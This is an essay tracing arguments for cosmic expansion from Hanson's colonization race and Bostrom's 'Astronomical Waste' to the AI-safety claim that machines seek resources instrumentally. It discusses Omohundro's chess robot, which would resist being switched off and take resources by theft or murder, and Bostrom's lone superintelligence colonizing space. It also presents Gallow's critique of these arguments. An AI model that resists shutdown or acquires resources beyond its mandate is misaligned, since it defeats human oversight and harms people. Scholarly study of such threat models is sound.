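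A slower group can therefore do well if it starts with a broad territory of its own. It is in much more danger if it leaves as one of many small groups that mix along the same frontier. The number and size of those groups depend on what happens before anyone leaves.

### Agreement before departure

Bostrom argued in 2004 that unrestrained evolution might gradually eliminate everything we care about, even if it kept producing intelligent and complex beings. He thought that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent this, by changing which ways of life succeed. For example, it could tax the fastest reproducers and use the money to support art or leisure. In *What is a Singleton?*, he says one possible advantage of a singleton is that it could avoid a space colonization race that burns up the cosmic commons, but that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

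Hanson wrote in 2008 that the "crucial era" for coordination begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. For example, a group that sets out at 0.1c for a star 1,000 light years away will take 10,000 years to get there. A better ship that leaves 5,000 years later at 0.5c will arrive 3,000 years before them.

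As growth and innovation slow, the home system loses this advantage. Once enough different colonists are moving away fast enough, neither threats nor rewards from home can reach them in time, and in Hanson's words "the competition genie would be out of the bottle". To prevent this, a government might have to keep all the colonists nearly alike for a million years. Each colonist would have to suppress unwelcome changes in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self.

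Such a failure could also happen on Earth. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. It gives the rise of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had decided this should happen.

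Assadi considers three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Independent powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. If all three are absent, he finds it hard to see what else would prevent it. Someone who gave each condition a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, would have to accept at least a one in eight chance that humanity will not choose its future. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular number, but he does argue that only someone very confident that at least one of these conditions will hold can dismiss the possibility.

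His examples of voluntary restraint on Earth are encouraging but harder to repeat in space. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They needed no outside authority because they could watch each other, whereas colonists 69 light years apart would learn of a violation 69 years after it happened.

Easy defence might not reduce the pressure to hurry at the frontier either. Hanson already assumed that developed oases would be easy to defend. That protects settlers, but it intensifies the race for empty oases, because whoever arrives first can stay. Only those content with what they already had would be free of the pressure.

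Artificial intelligence might make long agreements easier to keep. Assadi suggests that AI systems that don't age could preserve a civilization's values through error correction, enforce its laws and restore earlier versions of themselves if their goals drifted. But he notes that a world government which lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time available. He also warns that attempts to stop competition could create serious risks.

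### Rivals who want the race

An agreement to slow down is possible only if the parties would rather not race. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often treat as one. In the first, everyone would prefer to expand more slowly but hurries because the others do, which better coordination could solve. In the second, some agents have an advantage because of what they want, and others can't copy it without giving up their own aims. A Locust that wants to burn resources would have no reason to join an agreement against burning them.

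Carlsmith questioned what the AI researcher Paul Christiano had called the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power. Shulman's Eudaimonians rely on the same idea. Carlsmith thought the assumption might fail if the Locusts could gain even a little speed by burning a galaxy that the Eudaimonians wanted to keep. It might also fail if the best strategy involved lying or causing suffering, which good agents might refuse to do.

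A participant in a recent online discussion of Wei Dai's essays offered a small model of the first problem. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each chooses how much of its half to burn in the contest and wins a share of the new galaxy in proportion to what it burned. If both try to end up with as much as possible, each burns a quarter of a galaxy. They then split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, each would have finished with a whole galaxy.

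Replacing one player with a Locust shows how the second problem differs. The Locust cares only about winning new territory, so it burns everything it owns. The other player does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves it with 0.59 galaxies after the Locust wins 71 per cent of the new one. This is worse than 0.75, and there is no agreement to offer the Locust, but the other player is far from ruined. The danger grows if the contest is repeated, because the Locust enters the next round with more to burn.

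Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, including ways to stop Locust-like agents from being created or becoming powerful. He found this frightening, because whoever could block unwanted competitors could also block change, growth and dissent. He was also reluctant to assume that a world of Locusts would be worthless. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and nobody knows whether minds like that would be conscious.

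One of Carlsmith's readers put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that leaving the Locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith had remarked in the talk on how confidently people tell him that defence will be easy. Even if they are right, defenders can keep only what they reach before the Locusts do.

Others in the discussion of Dai's essays doubted that a civilization would gain more by burning more of its resources. One thought that even a small fraction of those resources could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed. Raising a probe's speed from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times as much energy and gets it to a target a billion light years away about 9 million years earlier. Raising it to 0.9999c takes another 3.3 times as much and gains less than a million years. But even that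 smaller gain would let the probe arrive first, so diminishing returns alone wouldn't end the race. The racers would stop adding energy only when dust, radiation or some other physical limit made it useless.

Competitors that reach the speed limit might then put their resources into sending more probes. Sandberg expected them to gamble on accidents in transit, with each probe like a lottery ticket and each side's chance of winning proportional to its resources. The small two-galaxy model describes almost exactly this contest, and its players use up half of what they own. A sceptic had pointed out that most of the matter lies between the home system and the edge, and that the frontier would probably be far away by the time settlers in that region had drawn much energy from it. The participant who offered the model replied that extra colony ships and escorts would still be useful after extra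 speed no longer was. Settlers in the middle would also still have new targets within range if probes couldn't cross the universe in one flight and settlers could harvest a star quickly.

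## From expanders that dominate to machines that want resources

Hanson's colonists hurry because someone else will take the next oasis if they don't. A machine with no rivals has no such reason, yet some later writers on artificial intelligence expected even that machine to spread through space. Their argument was about what matter and energy are useful for. It is easy to confuse with the older arguments because they can all lead to the same conclusion, that machines will take apart asteroids.

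### Four arguments for expansion

The argument from value is the one behind More's Principles:

1. Some things, such as long lives or new minds, are good, and more of them would be better.
2. Matter and energy in space could provide more of them.
3. Providing them would not destroy anything more important.

The conclusion is that people should expand. The argument from selection, which Hanson worked out for the frontier, has no premise about what is good:

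1. Agents differ in how fast they spread, and their descendants inherit the difference.
2. Nobody can hold the fast ones back.
3. The spreading goes on for many generations.

It follows that the fastest spreaders will come to hold the frontier. The argument from rivalry, which applies to Moravec's Exes, is about pressure on each agent:

1. Two or more agents can reach each other or the same resources.
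2. An agent that stays small while another grows will lose something it wants.
3. The agents can't enforce an agreement to stop.

Each of them therefore has a reason to grow, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. The argument from usefulness concerns a single agent and its goal:

1. The agent chooses the means that best serve its goal.
2. More matter and energy would help it reach that goal.
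3. Getting them would cost the agent less, by its own standards, than they would add.

So the agent has a reason to get more resources. People who call resources a convergent instrumental goal mean that the last two premises are true for almost any goal an agent might have.

| Argument | Needs rivals? | Needs variation among agents? | Needs long periods? | Needs a particular value? | Matter used |
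|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | No | No | No | Yes, one that more matter keeps serving | As much as the value calls for, perhaps all of it |
| Selection | Others who want the same territory, but no conflict | Yes, and descendants must inherit it | Yes | No | Whatever speeds up the next launch |
| Rivalry | Yes | No | No | Only something that a rival could take | Enough to keep up |
| Usefulness | No | No | No, but distant harvests need a patient agent | No, but the goal must gain from more resources | Until more would cost the agent more than it adds |

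Rivalry and selection often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In the contest for a second galaxy, the two players each burned a quarter of a galaxy, but they were identical, so selection had no differences to act on. In Hanson's model, selection favors the fastest colonists, who can take the frontier without ever meeting the colonists they leave behind.

### A machine with no rivals

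Suppose a machine controls the solar system, has no rivals anywhere and wants only to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom (2012) used this goal in *The Superintelligent Will* as an example of how little a powerful mind's aims might resemble ours.

When there is only one machine, selection can't favour one type over another, and nobody can force the machine to grow. The argument from value might persuade us that its expansion would be good or bad, but it would influence the machine only if the machine shared that value. The argument from usefulness is the only one that still gives the machine a reason to expand, because it could calculate more digits with the matter and energy of a second star.

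But a machine that acted on this reason might not stay alone. To use other stars it would have to send out self-copying machines, and some of the copies might drift from the original goal, as Benford worried in 1982. A few thousand years later it could have neighbours with different goals, and it would then be subject to selection and rivalry. A cautious machine might stay at home to avoid this. Bostrom similarly wrote that a singleton unsure of its stability might choose not to develop technologies that could threaten it. The argument from usefulness is therefore stronger for a machine that can copy its goals reliably.

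### A goal that takes very little

Bostrom argued that even a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might acquire resources without limit, although the paperclips seem to need only a short piece of wire. After making them, the machine could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources.

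This assumes that the checks use up nothing the machine values. Suppose the machine starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having made a mistake, and each check misses a mistake one time in a thousand. After three checks, the chance of an uncorrected mistake is one in a trillion. If each check uses up even a ten-trillionth of the value the machine places on success, a fourth check is still worthwhile but a fifth is not. The machine would stop long before it needed an asteroid. It would also stop if its designers had told it to accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success, provided they also made sure that it had no other reason to continue.

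The time it takes to acquire resources can also be a reason not to seek them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Enhancing its own mind or hoarding resources would delay the milk, so the machine would be irrational to do either.

A small goal can still require a lot of resources if nobody knows in advance how many it will take. Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. A proof might fit in a few hundred pages, and the machine would need nothing more once it had found and checked one. But until then, it couldn't rule out that one more computer would make the difference.

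A machine whose goal is only to have 32 paperclips might still need an army to stop a rival from melting them down. If so, its modest goal would not protect anyone nearby.

### A population in which most are content

A million machines might each have a small asteroid or comet, and all but one might be content with what they have. If the exception copies itself onto unclaimed rocks and its descendants double in number every ten years, they will make up about half the population after 200 years and about 99.9 per cent after 300.

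Selection fully explains this change, even though none of the original machines has come to want anything new. A machine picked at random after 300 years is probably an expander, but selection alone gives the designer of a contented machine no reason to expect that machine to become one. Similarly, all our ancestors had children, but plenty of people today don't want any.

Rivalry puts pressure on the contented machines only if the expanders threaten something those machines want. If there are enough empty rocks, the contented machines can ignore the expanders for a long time. If the expanders start taking occupied rocks, the contented machines may have to grow to defend themselves, like Moravec's contented Exes with a greedy neighbour.

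The argument from usefulness instead gives reason to doubt that many machines would be content with few resources to begin with. A machine that wants a single asteroid to last forever could use spare parts, lookouts and a second asteroid in reserve. If nearly every goal gives a machine some reason to take more, few machines will be content unless designers deliberately make them so.

In the earlier example, about 990 of a thousand alien civilizations stayed at home. If resources help with almost any goal and are easy to collect, most of those 990 should expand too. The empty sky would then be evidence that few civilizations with such machines have ever existed. Anyone who thinks such civilizations are common but stay at home must also think that the argument from usefulness usually fails.

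### Bostrom on wasted stars

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the scale of the resources that the 1990s futurists wanted to use. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. Using Bradbury's estimate for a computer powered by one star, he gave each star 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. Bostrom concluded that every century of delay in colonizing it loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

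The calculation allows for 10²⁵ people around each star, which is within the range Bradbury gave for a Matrioshka brain. Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans only, with ten billion around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

He needed several premises about value to turn these numbers into a reason for action. The future lives must be worth living, their value must add up, and lives in the distant future must count about as much as lives now. He argued that a similar conclusion follows even if the last two premises are relaxed somewhat. Someone who thinks that extra lives eventually add no value could reject it.

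Bostrom recommended patience. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if their resources stayed usable for one billion, waiting ten million years would lose only 1 per cent of them. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of never colonizing would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years. Bostrom could recommend this because his calculation included no rivals. In Hanson's race, a colonist who waited that long would find the oases gone.

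He noted a reason for haste unrelated to rivals. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive would want the technology to arrive before those people died of old age, so that they could enjoy the results. This person would have to balance speed against safety.

"Astronomical Waste" is therefore a new version of the argument from value. Bostrom replaced More's call for growth with a calculation about what would be good. That calculation gives no reason to think that a machine with other aims would expand.

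### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including one to acquire resources. He defined these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in March 2008, using a chess-playing robot as his example (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). The robot would try to get more computing power because that would help it play better chess. It would resist being switched off because that would end its games. Nothing in the goal of playing chess would make it care whom it hurt, and Omohundro thought it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The resources he had in mind were space, time, free energy and matter, which help with "almost all goals".

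Part of Omohundro's argument explained how such a machine comes to pursue its goal consistently. Suppose somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. They could travel in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up any better off. Competitors can exploit such preferences, so markets and evolution tend to remove them. But Omohundro pointed out that this pressure acts only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A machine that examined its own design could look for every weakness it might have and fix them all, if that didn't take too many resources.

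This was a clear break with Moravec and Hanson, because competition no longer had to shape the machines. The argument is weaker for a machine that is alone. Bostrom later observed that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs, and may save effort by not fixing them. Still, a machine doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to seek resources, since the chess robot only has to notice that a second computer would improve its game.

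Omohundro expected machines to acquire more resources and to use the ones they had more efficiently. The abstract of a related paper, Omohundro (2007), lists "atomically precise physical structures" and reversible computation among the results of an efficiency drive. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that improving efficiency takes effort once and helps for the rest of the machine's life, so a machine would want to do it early. The article says machines may get other people's resources by trade, theft or murder, but it also predicts that they will develop better solar and fusion power. A chess robot might start by improving its own search algorithm, since that is easier to reach than resources in space.

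Omohundro sometimes applied his argument too widely. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that the drives apply to companies, insect hives and bacteria. A company's directors may well reason that more money would help them, but a bacterium divides without considering what division is for. Bacteria that divide quickly are common because they left more descendants, and that explanation relies on selection, not on the argument from usefulness.

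### Bostrom's lone superintelligence

In 2012 Bostrom combined two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals would still pursue some of the same means, including resources. Together, the theses allow someone to predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its final goal.

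Bostrom argued that a superintelligence without competitors would not be satisfied with just enough computers to run its own mind, even though it would lack the concern for status that often leads people to accumulate wealth. First, advanced technology could turn ordinary matter into whatever served the machine's goal, including faster computers, backups and defences. Second, acquiring that matter would take very little effort, since one successful self-replicating probe could start the colonization of much of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to plan better for that planet and protect it.

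The 1990s literature, and Tipler before it, matters most to Bostrom's argument because it bears on how many resources expansion would take. A machine would need a strong reason to visit each star if every one required a separate expedition, but a weak reason may be enough if its probes can build more probes. The machine must still value the results enough to wait for them. Bostrom argued that if a machine discounts the future at a steady rate, expansion won't stop being worthwhile at some later date, because the present value of the resources a later launch uses shrinks along with that of its benefits. But each harvest is still discounted for the delay after its launch. If a machine values things 1 per cent less for every year of delay, a harvest 1,000 years after launch must be worth 23,000 times the resources used, which a self-replicating probe might manage. A harvest after 10,000 years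 would have to be worth about 4 × 10⁴³ times the resources used, so a probe that used only one kilogram of matter would have to bring in more than the mass of the galaxy.

Bostrom expected a patient machine to build a growing sphere of infrastructure until the expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach. This would use space more thoroughly than Hanson predicted. Hanson's leading colonists have to move on before they can use resources that take a long time to exploit, but a lone machine can send settlers to every system it passes and give them a million years to do the work.

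Bostrom also pointed out that competition, which the 1990s arguments usually treated as the reason anyone had to grow, could sometimes weaken the reason to expand. If others have already claimed everything within reach, a latecomer may find nothing worth launching a probe for. He thought uncertainty about other superintelligences complicated the question in ways nobody yet understood.

### What the references show about influence

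The three later papers share people as well as ideas with the Extropians. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons", Hanson thanked 26 people for comments, including Bostrom, Wei Dai, Sandberg, Leitl, Tipler and Alexander Chislenko. So Bostrom had commented on the selection argument by July 1998. More also thanked him that year for comments on the Principles.

"Astronomical Waste" shows the influence of earlier work most clearly. Bostrom cited Bradbury for the computing power of a star, Drexler for molecular nanotechnology and Moravec's *Robot* for a lower estimate of the brain's processing power. He thanked Hanson for comments but did not cite his paper on colonization. He didn't need Hanson's predictions about who would colonize space to estimate what it could hold. The race Hanson described appears in Bostrom's essay on singletons, which uses the phrase "cosmic commons".

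The reference list of *The Superintelligent Will* includes neither Hanson nor Moravec. Bostrom credited Omohundro with two "pioneering" papers on convergent instrumental goals and said the underlying idea was the same, though he disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The paper does cite one Extropian source, an article Chislenko published in *Extropy Online* in 1997, for the idea that software minds might swap memories and skills until they resembled a "functional soup".

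It is harder to say where Omohundro got his ideas. His efficient machines resemble Sandberg's Jupiter brains, which also relied on molecular engineering and reversible computing, but he could have learned about both from Drexler and from physicists such as Bennett. Ben Goertzel, who had criticized the Extropians in 2000, co-edited the volume that contained "The Basic AI Drives". This shows how small the field was, but Goertzel's past interests are poor evidence of what Omohundro had read.

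The documented influence is therefore strongest for the amount of resources in space and the technology for gathering them. Bostrom knew the selection argument and used it elsewhere, but he cited Omohundro for the argument that machines would seek resources because they are useful. Moravec's Exes and Bostrom's superintelligence both turn inert matter into computers, but the references don't support the claim that Bostrom took the idea from Moravec. Authors don't always cite everything that shaped their thinking, however.

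The idea of converting matter has also moved from one argument to another. *Paperclips Can't Fight Back* contrasts the futurist Ray Kurzweil's hope that the "dumb" matter of the universe will become intelligent with the fear that machines will gather resources as a side effect of some other goal. Kurzweil sees the conversion as the universe's destiny, while people worried about AI think it would be an accident of careless design. Only the second group argues from what advanced machines would have reason to want, though someone who reads both may think that two independent schools agree about what such machines will do.

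### Whether most goals favour more resources

The philosopher Gallow challenges the argument from usefulness by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Having a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, he writes, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money would not be worth the time. Similarly, a galaxy might be useful to a machine without it being rational for the machine to go and get one.

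Some people answer that acquiring things would cost a superintelligence much less. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about the machine's desires. He has a point, since a machine might dislike disturbing asteroids. But part of the cost is the energy needed to launch a probe, which better engineering can reduce whatever the machine wants.

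Gallow then asks what a machine would choose if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagines drawing them at random, so that every complete way the world might go is equally likely to please the machine, and how much it likes some of these outcomes is no evidence of how much it likes the others. He proves that the machine is then equally likely to prefer either act in any single choice between two. For example, it has a 50 per cent chance of preferring "take the asteroid" to "leave it alone".

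With more options or a series of choices, he does find three biases. The machine is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many situations it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It also tends to prefer choices that lead to further choices. For example, suppose it sees five prizes one at a time and must take the current one or wait for the next. If each is equally likely to be its favorite, it will pass up the first one four times out of five.

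Gallow warns that a machine's preference for further choices need not lead it to gather resources, even though resources usually give their owner more options. The preference can also put the machine's survival at risk. In his example, a machine can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Other things being equal, a machine with random desires will probably play, because more of the possible plans involve playing.

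One reader objected that Gallow's single choices have no later stage, so they can't capture the argument that an agent gathers resources now to do better later. Gallow also considers series of choices, which partly answers the objection, but the assumption that desires are random raises a further problem.

Suppose a machine can attempt a job immediately with a 50 per cent chance of success, or gather resources first and raise the chance to 90 per cent. If it cares only about whether the job gets done, it will gather resources. But Gallow's random machine may also care about how the job gets done. It might like succeeding without the resources far more than succeeding with them, or even prefer failure. Across all the desires it could have, it is again equally likely to favour either act. In this example, gathering resources also leaves less to chance, which would count slightly in its favour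 if there were a third option. Gallow doubts that gathering resources leaves less to chance in general.

The disagreement is thus mostly about which goals to expect. Bostrom's examples are machines that care about a result and are indifferent to almost everything else, such as how many asteroids they use up. Gallow's machine has an independent preference about every detail of history. Engineers seem unlikely to build either one exactly. Gallow notes that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a random desire, but he sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. He concludes that armchair reasoning supports only weak predictions, and that people would need to study empirically what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

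A machine trained to run a steelworks, for instance, would probably want to make steel, and more ore and energy would help it do so. It might also have learned to stay within its budget, obey its permits and leave the neighbours' land alone, and each of these would give it a reason not to expand. Whether it tried to acquire the next valley, or the next asteroid, would depend on how much it cared about these limits compared with making another tonne of steel.
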